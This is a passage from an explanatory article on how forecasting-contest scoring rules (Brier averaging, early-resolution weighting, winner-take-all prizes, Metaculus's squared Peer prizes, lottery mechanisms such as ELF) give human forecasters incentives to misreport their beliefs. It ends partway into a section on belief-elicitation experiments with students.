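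Sempere and Lawsen prove a stronger result for the middle of that range. Any report between 40% and 60% will worsen her average of 0.16 whatever happens, because it is more than 0.4 away from both 0 and 1, and the penalty is therefore above 0.4² = 0.16.

Skipping uncertain questions lowers her expected average, which gives her a reason to skip more. If she could answer five questions, with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, answering them all would give an expected average of 0.15. The last three each have an expected score above 0.15, so dropping them lowers the average to 0.07. The 10% question is now above her average too. She gets the best expected average, 0.05, by answering only the question she is surest about. Requiring a minimum number of questions limits this incentive but does not remove it. The organiser loses forecasts on the most uncertain questions and cannot tell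 a skilful forecaster from one who chose easy questions.

Averaging the difference from the crowd's score has a similar effect. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it will not happen. On Good Judgment Open's 0-to-2 scale, she can beat the crowd by only 0.005. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters beat the crowd by about 0.05 on average, so such a forecaster would worsen her average by entering a perfect forecast.

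Good Judgment Open avoids this in its contests by adding up the differences and giving zero for a skipped question. A forecaster should then answer whenever she expects to beat the crowd even slightly, and she can gain the most on questions where the crowd is badly wrong. In Good Judgment's *Meet the Winners of the 2025 University Forecasting Challenge*, one winner attributes over half of his overall score to a question about the Booker Prize. He thought the crowd was far too confident, so he kept his probability for each of the six options close to one in six.

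An organiser who wants a forecast on every question can require one. Sempere and Lawsen also suggest scoring each forecaster as if she had entered the crowd's median until she enters her own forecast. She could then no longer protect her average by skipping a question.

### Copying the crowd

Adding up scores can create the opposite problem, where people answer questions they know nothing about. Suppose a contest compares each entrant's Brier penalty with the average penalty of the others. Two forecasters say 20% and 60%, and a newcomer enters their average, 40%. If the event happens, the others' penalties are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, and hers is 0.36. If it doesn't happen, theirs average 0.20 and hers is 0.16, so she gains 0.04 either way.

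The 0.04 she gains is the variance of the two forecasts she copied. With any crowd, the copier's gain equals the variance of the crowd's forecasts, so it is never negative and doesn't depend on the outcome. Under a cumulative score, she should therefore copy the average forecast on every question she can find. She gains most where the crowd disagrees most, even though her forecasts add no information.

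What an entrant earns by copying the crowd's forecast depends on the organiser's choice of baseline. SportsPredict's *scoring faq* describes a football contest that awards 100 points for each unit of Brier score by which an entrant beats the field's average score, with multipliers in the later rounds. In the example, an entrant who could work out the average forecast would gain four points by copying it, before any multiplier. Cleaning the Glass' *Predict Scoring FAQ*, for a basketball contest, instead subtracts the score of the crowd's median forecast, so copying that forecast earns zero. Good Judgment Open subtracts the median of everyone's scores, which gives almost the same result on a yes/no question.

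The points that Metaculus used until November 2023 are the best-known example of a score that was proper on each question but rewarded people for forecasting on more questions. According to Metaculus, one component measured a forecast against a fixed standard and another compared it with every other forecaster's. The system combined the log score with a simulated bet at odds set by the other forecasts, which a forecaster won or lost depending on which side of those odds her forecast fell. Each part was proper, and so was their sum, so she had no reason to misreport her beliefs on any question considered alone.

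But the designers also wanted forecasters to gain points when they were collectively right, so a forecaster who agreed with a good crowd usually gained points, and her total grew with each question she added. The part of the score that compared forecasters also grew with the number of people forecasting, which made popular questions more valuable. It counted about 3.3 times as much on a question with 180 forecasters as on one with 20.

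On the scale where 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100, an honest 80% has an expected score of +28 and an honest 95% has +71. Someone who copies a well-calibrated crowd's 80% on 300 questions therefore expects about 8,400 points, while a specialist whose research takes her to 95% on 50 questions expects about 3,600. The old points used a different scale, but their fixed-standard component also favoured answering more questions.

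In *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, Sempere warned that someone could reach the Metaculus top 100 within a few months by entering the community median "with no thought". The estimate rests on expert opinion (Lawsen was a top-50 Metaculus forecaster), and nobody seems to have tested it. Sempere and Lawsen did find that at least one of the site's top ten performed worse per question than the community prediction.

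They do not think copying is always harmful. A newcomer who starts from the crowd's forecast and adjusts it slightly may improve the aggregate, and will get a lot of practice. But people who copy hundreds of forecasts seldom return to update them, and the old copies slow the aggregate's response to news.

The Peer score that Metaculus uses now still rewards copying other forecasters. If the other two forecasters say 20% and 60%, copying their average earns a Peer score of +14 if the event happens and +6 if it does not. To deter copying, Metaculus hides the community prediction at the start of many tournament questions. It can also score only the forecasts standing when it reveals that prediction.

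### Averaging over time

A tournament rewards waiting if it averages a forecaster's score over only the days when she had an active forecast. Suppose the honest forecast on a question is 50% for the first month and 90% for the second. Someone who forecasts throughout expects an average Brier penalty of 0.17, while someone who joins at the start of the second month expects 0.09.

Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, note that several studies filled in the missing days with the average score of people who had already forecast. That still helps latecomers, because the crowd improves as information arrives. They propose scoring missing days as 50% forecasts on yes/no questions, and giving more weight to later days, when forecasting should be easier.

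Questions that can close early create a more serious distortion. In the earlier two-day example, the best report moved only from 40% to 50%, but Sempere and Lawsen give an example with a far larger gap. Their question is due to stay open for 52 weeks. The event has a 10% chance of happening within the first two weeks, and if it does, the question closes. If it doesn't happen by then, it cannot happen at all, and the question resolves "no" at the end of the year. The forecaster reports *q* for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened, 0% for the other fifty.

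If the event happens, her score is the average over a question that lasted only two weeks, which is (1 − *q*)². If it does not, she has two weeks with a penalty of *q*² and fifty with a penalty of zero, so her average is (2/52)*q*². Her expected penalty is

0.1(1 − *q*)² + 0.9 × (2/52)*q*² = 0.1(1 − *q*)² + 0.0346*q*²

As *q* rises, this changes at the rate −0.2(1 − *q*) + 0.0692*q*. Setting the rate to zero gives

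*q* = 0.1/0.1346 = 0.743

So she should report about 74% when she believes 10%. Her expected penalty is 0.081 if she reports honestly and 0.026 if she reports 74%. Even reporting 100% would beat the honest report, with an expected penalty of 0.035.

The cause is a weight that depends on the outcome. Her first two weeks make up her whole score if the event happens, but only one twenty-sixth of it if it does not. That multiplies the odds of her best report by 26, from 1 to 9 up to 26 to 9. In general, if the event can happen only in the first fraction *w* of the scheduled time, her best report is

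*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

For a one-year question, this gives:

| Period in which the event can happen | Best report if she believes 1% | Best report if she believes 10% | Best report if she believes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 79% | 98% | over 99% |
| First two weeks | 21% | 74% | 95% |
| First three months | 4% | 31% | 73% |
| First six months | 2% | 18% | 57% |

The paper's most extreme figure is an arithmetic slip. For a single day in a two-year question, the paper gives 99.86% as the best report for someone who believes the probability is 1%, but the formula gives about 88%.

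Few questions are this lopsided. A less extreme example is an event with a 25% chance of happening on each of four days, if it has not happened already. The honest forecasts at the start of each day are 68%, 58%, 44% and 25%. The first day's forecast makes up the whole score if the event happens that day, half if it happens on the second, a third if it happens on the third, and a quarter if it happens on the fourth or never. With those weights, the best reports are 84%, 68%, 48% and 25%. The distortion is smaller than in the previous example and disappears by the last day.

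Sempere and Lawsen argue that this problem is worth worrying about because the questions vulnerable to it can be the ones that matter most. They imagine a question posted on a forecasting site at the start of the Cuban missile crisis about the chance of a nuclear exchange within two years.

Sempere and Lawsen also suspect that the flaw may have affected research findings. The Good Judgment Project improved its combined forecasts by "extremizing" them, which means pushing them towards 0% or 100%. In the four-day example, Sempere and Lawsen push the honest forecasts out to 75%, 65%, 35% and 20% and find that the expected score improves. But the two forecasts that moved up account for all of the gain, and the two that moved down made the score worse. The flaw rewards pushing forecasts towards the answer that can arrive early, not towards both ends. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect on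 the project's findings was small.

### Counting the time after an early resolution

The repair is to divide by the question's full scheduled length, counting the time after an early resolution as zero. In the one-year example, the penalty becomes (2/52)(1 − *q*)² if the event happens and stays at (2/52)*q*² if it does not. The expected penalty is then

(2/52) × [0.1(1 − *q*)² + 0.9*q*²]

The factor of 2/52 now applies to both outcomes, so the best report is 10%. In effect, each day becomes a separate question with a weight the organiser fixed in advance.

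Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) announced a fix for early resolutions, and in 2021 Sempere and Lawsen cited the site as handling them correctly. Users find the resulting scores odd, however. For example, if a forecaster says 90% from the first day of a one-year question and the event happens after two weeks, she earns +85 for those two weeks and zero for the other fifty, so her score for the question is about +3. If she had given 90% to "no" all year and the event had not happened, she would have earned the full +85. She may reasonably feel that the site has penalised her because the event came quickly.

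Metaculus also had to discourage people from joining questions at the last minute. The 2016 system gave late forecasts very little weight, and at some point the site added a 50% bonus for a forecaster's final prediction. According to Metaculus, the bonus applied only if the question reached its closing date before it resolved. For someone who never updated, this made the weight depend on the outcome again, because her forecast earned the bonus only if the event had not happened by the closing date. The site later dropped the bonus because it decided that the bonus did more harm than good.

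A contest can avoid the problem by adding up daily scores without dividing by anything. Cleaning the Glass awards ten points a day for each unit of Brier score by which a forecaster beats the crowd, so a day is worth the same however long the question lasts. The weighted average that Schuler and colleagues propose is strictly proper if the number of days is fixed in advance. But if an organiser divided by the weights of only the days before an early closure, the flaw would return and be worse, because the early days have so little weight in a full year. With weights proportional to the day number, the forecaster who believes 10% in the one-year example should then report about 99%.

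### Whether Good Judgment Open still has the flaw

When Sempere and Lawsen contacted Good Judgment, which runs Good Judgment Open, the company replied that it already knew about the problem from an unpublished paper. It said it had raised the problem with IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, during the forecasting tournament the agency sponsored, but other participants had voted not to correct it. It added that its professional superforecasters use a separate platform with a proper scoring rule.

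Good Judgment Open, the public site, appears to have kept the flaw. Its rules, last updated in August 2023, average a forecaster's daily differences from the crowd and multiply the result by the percentage of "possible days" on which the forecaster had a forecast standing. Questions about whether something will happen "before" or "by" a date generally close as soon as it happens, and the rules make no adjustment for this. Unless "possible days" includes days after the question has closed, the calculation that produced 74% still applies. Subtracting the crowd's score does not help, because no forecaster controls it. Questions about how things will stand "as of" a date generally stay open until that date, so they do not have this problem.

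The site's contests, which it calls challenges, have a related fault. Some questions have deadlines after the challenge ends. Such a question counts towards the ranking if the event happens before the challenge ends. If the answer is still unknown by then, the question moves to a later challenge and does not count in the current one. If a question can resolve early only as "yes", a forecaster who cares only about the current ranking should therefore report 100%, however unlikely she thinks the event is. That forecast may still lower her score in the later challenge, so she has a reason not to exaggerate if she plans to enter it.

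## What happens when only the top places win: game theory and simulation

Awarding prizes only to the top places can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, even when the organiser scores every forecast with a proper rule. Suppose two people forecast the same event, one believing it has an 80% chance and the other 90%, and the one with the better Brier score takes the only prize. If both are honest, the first forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Witkowski and colleagues use these beliefs to show how a winner-take-all contest rewards overstatement. Switching to another strictly proper rule would not help, because under any such rule the higher of two reports scores better when the event happens.

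The second forecaster can reason in the same way and go above 95%. Each has a reason to report a higher probability than the other until both say 100%, although they believe 80% and 90%, and the organiser breaks the tie with a coin toss. Neither then gains by lowering their report, since the toss gives each a 50% chance of winning and a lower report would win only on a "no".

With more entrants, the best forecaster may have no chance of winning with an honest forecast. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes an event with a true probability of 50%. Alice forecasts 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins otherwise. Alice can win only by saying 0% or 100%, which gives her an even chance.

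### When forecasters care about both score and rank

Real forecasters may care about their score as well as about winning. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models this as a game between two people forecasting one event. Each wants both a payment that follows a proper scoring rule and a bonus for beating the other, and a parameter sets how much the bonus matters. Each bases her belief on her own imperfect evidence and has to allow for what the other may report. In this game, forecasters who care about rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

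A simplified version shows how the two motives combine. Suppose the rival is equally likely to report anything from 0% to 100%, whatever the outcome. A forecaster who reports *q* then beats the rival with probability *q* if the event happens and 1 − *q* if it does not. Those are the payoffs of the straight-line scheme, so if she cared only about winning she should report 0% or 100%. If she believes *p*, and winning has weight *w* in her mind while the Brier score has weight 1 − *w*, her best report is

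*p* + *w*(2*p* − 1) / (2(1 − *w*))

up to a limit of 100%. A forecaster who believes 70% should report 75% if winning has a weight of 0.2 and 90% if it has a weight of 0.5. From 0.6 upwards she should report 100%.

When the answer is a number, competition can reward moving slightly away from other people's guesses rather than going to an extreme. Witkowski and colleagues imagine three people who all think a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three guess 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one guesses just below 0.5 while the others stay there, she wins whenever the answer is lower than her guess, which is almost half the time. A guess of 0 would win only a quarter of the time, less than if she had stayed at 0.5.

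### No fixed rule for picking a winner can fix this

A contest is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each entrant's best strategy, and strictly so if any other report lowers her chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest, one that picks the winner without randomness, is strictly incentive compatible.

The proof is a counting argument. With one yes/no question and everyone else's reports fixed, an entrant's report can make her win only on "yes", only on "no", on both or on neither. She has infinitely many possible reports but only these four cases, so among any five reports, at least two must win on exactly the same outcomes. Someone who believes one of those two does just as well by reporting the other. With *m* questions there are 2^*m* patterns of outcomes and 2^(2^*m*) sets of patterns on which she could win. That number is enormous even for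 ten questions, but it is finite, so the same argument applies.

The theorem shows only that some dishonest report does as well as the honest one. For example, if the prize always went to the entrant whose name came first in the alphabet, honest and dishonest reports would do equally well. The 80% and 90% example shows that a dishonest report can do better when the best score wins. An organiser who has only one prize and wants a strict incentive for honesty must let chance help choose the winner.

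### Simulated tournaments

Sempere and Lawsen used simulations to estimate how much a forecaster gains by distorting her reports. Their main simulation had five questions, each with a numerical answer drawn from a bell-like curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of about 20. One entrant, the perfect predictor, knew the exact curve. Thirty rivals estimated its centre and width with random errors. The simulation scored all entrants using the Metaculus rule of the time.

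| What the perfect predictor reported | Chance of a top-three place |
|---|---|
| The true curve on every question | 13.5% |
| One curve distorted (centre moved by 50, standard deviation changed by 12) | 16.2% |
| Two curves distorted (centres unmoved, standard deviations changed by 10) | 17.3% |

If all 31 entrants had been equally good, each would have had a 9.7% chance, so perfect knowledge raised that chance by less than four percentage points over five questions. Distorting the forecast on one question added nearly three more. With 5,000 simulated tournaments for each setting, the random error in each percentage is about half a point. The gain from distorting one forecast is too large to be chance, although it is somewhat overstated because it comes from the best of many settings. The further gain from distorting a second forecast could be noise.

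Distorting a single question helped much less once a tournament had roughly ten questions. But the incentive also depends on the field, so ten questions are not necessarily enough. In another simulation, with 100 entrants and 30 questions, the perfect predictor had about a 10% chance of reaching the top five. Forecasters whose curves had the right width on most questions but randomly wrong centres had about a 15% chance. Their errors lowered their average score but made it more variable, and a top-five place in a field of 100 requires an unusually good result.

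Sempere and Lawsen also ran 10,000 simulations of a tournament with ten yes/no questions and 35 entrants. Ten skilled forecasters reported honestly, with small errors, and ten others made every forecast somewhat more extreme. Another five skilled forecasters changed their answer to 0% or 100% at random on the question closest to 50%. The last ten were unskilled, with errors up to four times as large. The five who gambled on one question reached the top five most often, and the honest skilled forecasters reached it least often, behind even the unskilled group.

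The gamble works because most forecasters who take it lose little in rank. On a question with a true probability of 50%, an honest report always has a Brier score of 0.25, while a random choice of 0% or 100% scores 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Gambling worsens the forecaster's expected score by 0.25, but half the time it puts her 0.25 ahead of her honest rivals. When many skilled people have nearly equal totals, that lead can be enough to win a prize, and a forecaster who misses the prizes loses no more by finishing 30th than by finishing sixth.

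### Entrants who are behind exaggerate, and those ahead hedge

Honesty is not always the best strategy in a contest with many questions, though organisers often assume it is. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in which every event is the flip of a biased coin. One forecaster knows each coin's bias, and the others know nothing and say 50%.

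Suppose an informed forecaster and one uninformed rival predict tosses of coins that each have a 90% chance of landing on a favoured side. The rival reports 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25 on every coin. If the informed forecaster honestly reports 90%, she scores 0.01 when the favoured side comes up and 0.81 when it does not, so she wins if more than 70% of the coins land on the favoured side. If she reports 70%, her scores are 0.09 and 0.49, and she wins if more than 60% do. Whatever the number of coins, the cautious report wins whenever the honest one would, and it can also win when the honest one would not.

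Monroe and colleagues prove the general version with geometry. The winner under the Brier score is the entrant whose list of forecasts is closest to the list of outcomes. An informed forecaster wins more often by reporting halfway between her belief and everyone else's than by reporting close to her own, so there is no equilibrium in which all players are nearly honest. With 32 or more questions about coins that are 90% likely to land on one side, moving every forecast 20 points towards 50% beats any strategy whose forecasts are, on average, within four points of her belief.

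But her gain from hedging shrinks as the number of questions grows. Over ten questions, hedging raises her chance of winning from 96% to 99%. Over 32 questions, she already wins all but about eight times in 10,000 if she reports honestly. She still has a reason to report 70%, but it is so weak that a small reward for accuracy would outweigh it.

The same calculation also applies to a contest in progress. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 80% on the current question, and her only rival has forecast 50%. The remaining questions will change the gap between their total Brier scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point.

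| Her expected position on the other questions | Report that gives her the best chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 2 points behind | 97% |
| Level | 81% |
| 2 points ahead | 67% |

An entrant wants a more variable score when behind and a steadier one when ahead. Any one report has little effect here. Reporting 97% instead of 80% raises the trailing forecaster's chance of winning from 3.1% to 3.3%.

The middle row illustrates the paper's positive result. Two forecasters will be nearly honest if each thinks the contest is close and neither can predict the gap between their scores precisely. A small improvement in score then adds almost the same amount to the chance of winning wherever it comes, so maximising the chance of winning is almost the same as maximising the score. The proof limits how far any single report can be from the forecaster's belief. That limit shrinks in inverse proportion to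 the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes sixteen times as many questions. But if one forecaster is even slightly better, a contest with that many questions will usually not stay close.

The result covers only two forecasters. When there are several good ones, each has to beat the best of the others, whose score is likely to be higher than her own even if all are equally skilled. Monroe and colleagues therefore expect leading forecasters in real contests to exaggerate, as one Kaggle winner said he had done. They suggest that organisers reveal less on the leaderboard, so that entrants are less sure whether they are ahead or behind. They also conjecture that the best forecaster usually wins despite the distorted forecasts. That would be enough for a company using a contest to choose whom to hire, but not for one that wants to use the forecasts.

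### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery in which better scores buy better chances. They call it the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. For one question with *n* entrants, it has three steps:

1. Give each entrant a score between 0 and 1 under a proper rule, such as 1 minus the Brier score.
2. Start each entrant with a chance of 1/*n*, then add 1/*n* times the difference between her score and the average score of the others.
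3. Draw the winner using those chances, which always add up to 1.

For Alice, Bob and Charlie, the chances are:

| Entrant | Report | Chance if the event happens | Chance if it does not | Average if the true probability is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 50% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Bob | 90% | 50.7% | 10.7% | 30.7% |
| Charlie | 10% | 10.7% | 50.7% | 30.7% |

If the event happens, for example, Alice scores 0.75 and the others score 0.99 and 0.19, which average 0.59. Her chance of winning is a third plus a third of 0.16, or 38.7%. Before the outcome is known, she now has the best chance of the three, and reporting 100% would lower it to 30.3%. Her chance rises linearly with her own proper score, and her report cannot change anyone else's score, so honesty is her only best strategy. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because with a single prize she can only want a higher chance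 of getting it. The argument also holds if she thinks the others know more than she does.

The result depends heavily on luck. Nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so in a field of 100 a perfect forecaster whose rivals are all completely wrong wins 2% of the time. Averaging the chances over many questions and drawing one winner still gives everyone an incentive to report honestly, even when the questions are related, but the 2% limit remains. Witkowski and colleagues prove that with two entrants and one question, no other smooth, strictly incentive-compatible contest that treats entrants alike and always favours the more accurate one can favour her more strongly. They also prove that no such contest can rank people by the log score, because the log score's penalties have no limit.

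Their second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the winner a point. The entrant with the most points wins the prize. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%. Honesty remains the best strategy if entrants believe the questions are independent, meaning that learning about one gives no information about the others.

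The number of questions required can be very large. Suppose 100 people enter, and one is perfect while the other 99 are always completely wrong. Over 100 questions, the perfect forecaster can expect two points and each rival about one. But with 99 rivals, the chance that at least one of them gets four or more points is over 80%.

Witkowski and colleagues could guarantee a good winner only if the number of questions grew with the square of the number of entrants, *n*. Frongillo and colleagues put this at around a million questions for 100 entrants. They then proved that a number proportional to *n* log *n* is enough, and that I-ELF cannot do better. With the constants included, a 95% guarantee takes about 18 million questions under the old proof and 440,000 under the new one. If everyone were honest and the top score won, 1,520 would be enough.

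All these guarantees define a good winner loosely, as one whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best. A forecaster who was 30 percentage points off on every question would qualify, even against a perfect rival. Reducing the margin to 0.01 multiplies each required number of events by 100. These numbers cover the worst case, so an ordinary contest may need fewer events. Frongillo and colleagues compare them with a Kaggle basketball contest that they describe as having the equivalent of 2,278 events. But 2,278 is the number of possible pairings among 68 teams, and a knockout tournament of that size has only 67 games.

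### Accepting slightly dishonest reports

Frongillo and colleagues reduce the number of questions by giving up exact honesty. They borrow a family of methods from online learning, a branch of machine learning that studies how to choose among advisers as their records build up. In the simplest of these, which Frongillo and colleagues call Multiplicative Weights, the organiser adds up each entrant's scores over all the questions, multiplies the total by a small number η and takes the exponential. An entrant's chance of winning is her share of the resulting weights:

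exp(η × her total) / sum of exp(η × total) over all entrants

A very large η would give the prize to the top scorer, and an η of zero would make the contest a pure raffle. When η is small, one question changes an entrant's weight by only a few per cent, and the exponential curve is almost straight over that range. Her chance of winning therefore depends on her score on that question almost as it does under ELF. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if her report is further than a certain distance from her belief, some other report would give her a better chance of winning, whatever the other entrants do. The organiser can shorten that distance by reducing η.

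For an entrant who believes 80% and treats the others' weights as fixed, the best report is 81% when η is 0.1 and 90% when η is 1. A lower η therefore keeps reports closer to beliefs, but it also requires more questions. Suppose the best forecaster has 99 equally skilled rivals and beats each one's Brier score by 0.05 a question. With η at 0.1, she needs a lead of about 75 points to have a 95% chance of the prize, which takes about 1,500 questions, compared with roughly 700,000 under I-ELF. In general, the number of questions needed grows with log *n*, as it would if everyone were honest and the top score won, and no method can achieve slower growth.

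Contest organisers have rarely adopted any of these mechanisms. A single large prize attracts publicity, and a lottery will sometimes give it to someone who didn't do best. Sempere and Lawsen, who also suggest lotteries, note that the odds are hard to set. If a good forecast earns few extra tickets, people may not bother to research the question, and if it earns many, the incentive to gamble returns. Forecasters may also care more about a published ranking than about the money, and a lottery for the money would not change that incentive. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous where that is a concern.

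### When exaggeration improves the average

Competition may be less of a problem for an organiser who only wants the average of everyone's forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and others, who modelled forecasters with both public and private information. In that model, the simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones.

Honest forecasts all rely on the same public information, so their average gives it too much weight. Suppose nine people estimate a quantity, each using one public clue that they all see and one private clue, and all ten clues are equally reliable. Each honest forecast is halfway between the public clue and a private one, so the public clue has a weight of 50% in the average, when the best weight would be 10%. People trying to stand out from their rivals have a reason to rely more on what only they know. If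 each person gave the private clue a weight of 70%, the expected squared error of each forecast would rise from 0.50 to 0.58 times that of a single clue, but the error of the average would fall from 0.28 to 0.14.

Witkowski and colleagues reply that organisers need not use a simple average. More sophisticated methods, such as extremizing, consistently do better in practice and can make use of honest reports. In the example, an organiser who knew the public clue could work out each private clue from an honest forecast and combine all ten correctly, but not if each person had exaggerated by an unknown amount. Their reply shows that the simple average is a poor standard of comparison, but not that honest forecasts do better under every practical method.

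### Metaculus's squared prizes

Metaculus avoids a single winner by dividing its prize money among many entrants. Until March 2024, an entrant's share depended on the exponential of her total score, multiplied by the proportion of the time she had forecasts standing. Sylvain's post announcing a new rule, *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, says that one user had sometimes won more than 90% of the pool, which discouraged people who fell behind early. An entrant's share now depends on the square of her total Peer score, if that total is positive.

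Metaculus first considered making prizes proportional to the totals themselves, but found that this gave everyone a very small amount. A second post, by Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, compares squares with exponentials. It applies both to Peer scores and to Baseline scores, which compare a forecast with a fixed standard such as 50%. For the exponentials, Metaculus replaced the total with an average multiplied by a fixed number of questions, so that long tournaments would not give everything to one person. It then recalculated the prizes in past tournaments:

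| Prize rule | Average share for the best forecaster | Average share for the top ten | Prize for joining halfway, compared with joining at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 41% | 61% | 39% |
| Square of Baseline total | 12% | 59% | 25% |
| Square of Peer total | 21% | 73% | 25% |
| Exponential of Baseline (15 questions) | 26% | 76% | 3% |
| Exponential of Peer (30 questions) | 31% | 65% | 3% |

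Metaculus chose the square of the Peer total because it rewarded the best forecasters without ruling out latecomers. The squared Peer total also stays the same when a tournament adds five questions so easy that everyone says 99.9%, whereas a good forecaster's squared Baseline total doubles. The people in the tournaments used for the comparison were forecasting under the old rule, and might have acted differently under another.

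None of the five criteria in the post concerned honesty. The announcement tells entrants to maximise their total score by reporting their honest beliefs. Honest reporting does maximise that score, but the prize depends on its square. The new rule still encourages honesty more than the old one, which took the exponential of a total of log scores. The exponential roughly undoes the logarithms, so for an entrant with a small share of the pool, the old rule was close to the straight-line scheme.

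A calculation can test the claim by Metaculus that the new rule is "essentially proper" when there are enough questions. Suppose a forecaster believes 80%, keeps one forecast standing throughout, and expects *T* points from the other questions. For now, ignore the fact that everyone shares one pool, so that her prize is simply the square of her total. If *a* is her Peer score when the event happens and *b* is her Peer score when it does not, the odds of her best report are

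4 × (*T* + *a*) / (*T* + *b*)

The 4 is the odds implied by her belief. When her rivals say 50%, a correct forecast brings her total above *T* and a wrong one below it. Squaring makes each extra point worth more when her total is higher, so the "yes" outcome counts for more than it should.

| Points expected from other questions | Rivals' forecast | Best report for someone who believes 80% |
|---|---|---|
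| 600 | 50% | 84% |
| 6,000 | 50% | 80.4% |
| 600 | 80% | 80% |
| 600 | 95% | 75% |

The rule therefore gives a forecaster an incentive to move away from the crowd, though not always towards 0% or 100%. The incentive disappears if her rivals agree with her. It is also weak for a successful forecaster, since going from 80% to 84% in the first row raises her expected prize by less than 0.2%. A good forecaster who averages 20 Peer points a question would have 600 points after 30 questions and 6,000 after 300, so Metaculus's claim is reasonable for her.

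The claim is less accurate for an average entrant. Suppose she expects a total of zero from the other questions, give or take 300 points, and her rivals say 50%. She gets nothing if her total is negative, however low it is, so she has little to lose from a wrong forecast. Her best report is about 93%. In a tournament with about eleven times as many questions, the range would widen to 1,000 points either way and her best report would be 83%. Metaculus has since added another threshold. For tournaments ending after 1 June 2025, it pays no prize below $50 and gives the money to higher-scoring entrants instead. In the announcement's example, the third of five forecasters would have won $48 under the old rule and would now get nothing.

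Dividing one pool among everyone changes these results in two ways. First, an entrant with a large share cannot increase it much, because her own squared total is a large part of the sum by which Metaculus divides. If her rivals' totals stay the same whatever happens, she gains by moving away from the crowd when she has less than a quarter of the pool, like the forecaster who was behind in the two-person contest. When she has more than a quarter, she gains by moving towards the crowd, like the forecaster who was ahead. In the recalculated tournaments the best forecaster received 21% of the pool on average, so most entrants were below a quarter and a typical winner was close to it.

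Second, the sum of the scores can depend on the outcome. Witkowski and colleagues illustrate this with a simple contest in which an entrant's chance of winning is her score divided by the total of both entrants' scores. She believes the event has a 50% chance of happening, and her rival reports 100%. If the event does not happen, the rival scores zero and she wins whatever she reported, so her report matters only if the event happens. Her overall chance of winning is 71% if she honestly reports 50% and 74% if she reports 80%.

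In a Metaculus tournament, this effect can outweigh the effect of squaring. Suppose the forecaster and the leaders each expect 600 points from the other questions, and the leaders receive most of the prize pool while her share is small. She believes the event has an 80% chance. The leaders also report 80%, and a large field of weaker entrants reports 50%. If the event happens, the leaders' totals rise, so each of her points earns a smaller share of the pool. Her best report is therefore 75%, compared with 84% in the calculation without the shared pool. If she and the leaders each expected 6,000 points instead of 600, her best report would be 79.6%.

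## How people and language models respond to scoring rules in controlled experiments

Experiments can test whether the incentives described in the proofs change what people report. Economists have run many such experiments because they often need to know what study participants believe. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) cites earlier studies in which proper rules produced better reports than improper ones, and paying people under either kind of rule produced better reports than not paying them. But a rule that outperforms others can still leave a large gap between reports and beliefs.

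### Risk aversion and payment by lottery

Participants in early experiments tended to report probabilities closer to 50% than expected, and researchers suspected risk aversion was the cause. Suppose an experimenter pays $8 minus $8 times the Brier penalty, and a participant believes an event has an 80% chance. An honest report earns her $7.68 if the event happens and $2.88 if it does not. Reporting 74% earns her $7.46 or $3.62, which is 3 cents less on average but varies less with the outcome. If she values a payment in proportion to its square root, 74% is her best report.

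In 2013, Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed a remedy, the binarized scoring rule, which converts the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. In the version that Danz and colleagues used, a participant reports a probability *q* and a computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the event happens, she wins if *q* is above the smaller number, so her chance of winning is 1 − (1 − *q*)². If it does not happen, she wins if *q* is below the larger number, so her chance is 1 − *q*². Each chance is 1 minus a Brier penalty, so reporting her true belief gives her the best overall chance of the prize. As with the contest lotteries in the previous section, her attitude to risk no longer matters.

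Danz and colleagues report that the lottery version outperformed the cash version in early experiments, including Hossain and Okui's own, and quickly became economists' preferred method.

The lottery does not help if the participant also has a financial stake in the event. Suppose she believes the event has a 50% chance and will receive a separate $8 if it happens. With the same square-root attitude to money, her best report is 41% if the experimenter pays her score in cash and 29% if the experimenter pays by lottery with an $8 prize. The prize is worth less to her when she already has $8, so she hedges by lowering her report, which raises her chance of winning the prize if the event does not happen and she would otherwise have nothing. The lottery makes hedging worse here because the whole prize is at stake each time.

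### Explaining the incentives made reports less accurate

Danz and colleagues tested the lottery rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose a red or a blue urn, and participants knew the chance that it would choose red, such as 8 in 10. They first reported that chance, so the researchers knew the right answer. They then saw two balls drawn from the urn and updated their report after each. The prize was $8, and two of each participant's 30 reports counted for payment. Participants earned about $20 on average for 71 minutes, including $8 for turning up.

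The instructions told everyone that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. Groups of about 60 students differed only in what else they knew about the payment:

| Information about the payment | Wrong first reports | Wrong first reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accurate guesses were best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A description of the draw, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
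| The chances of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same chances, with a calculator to combine them | 32.5% | 39.8% |

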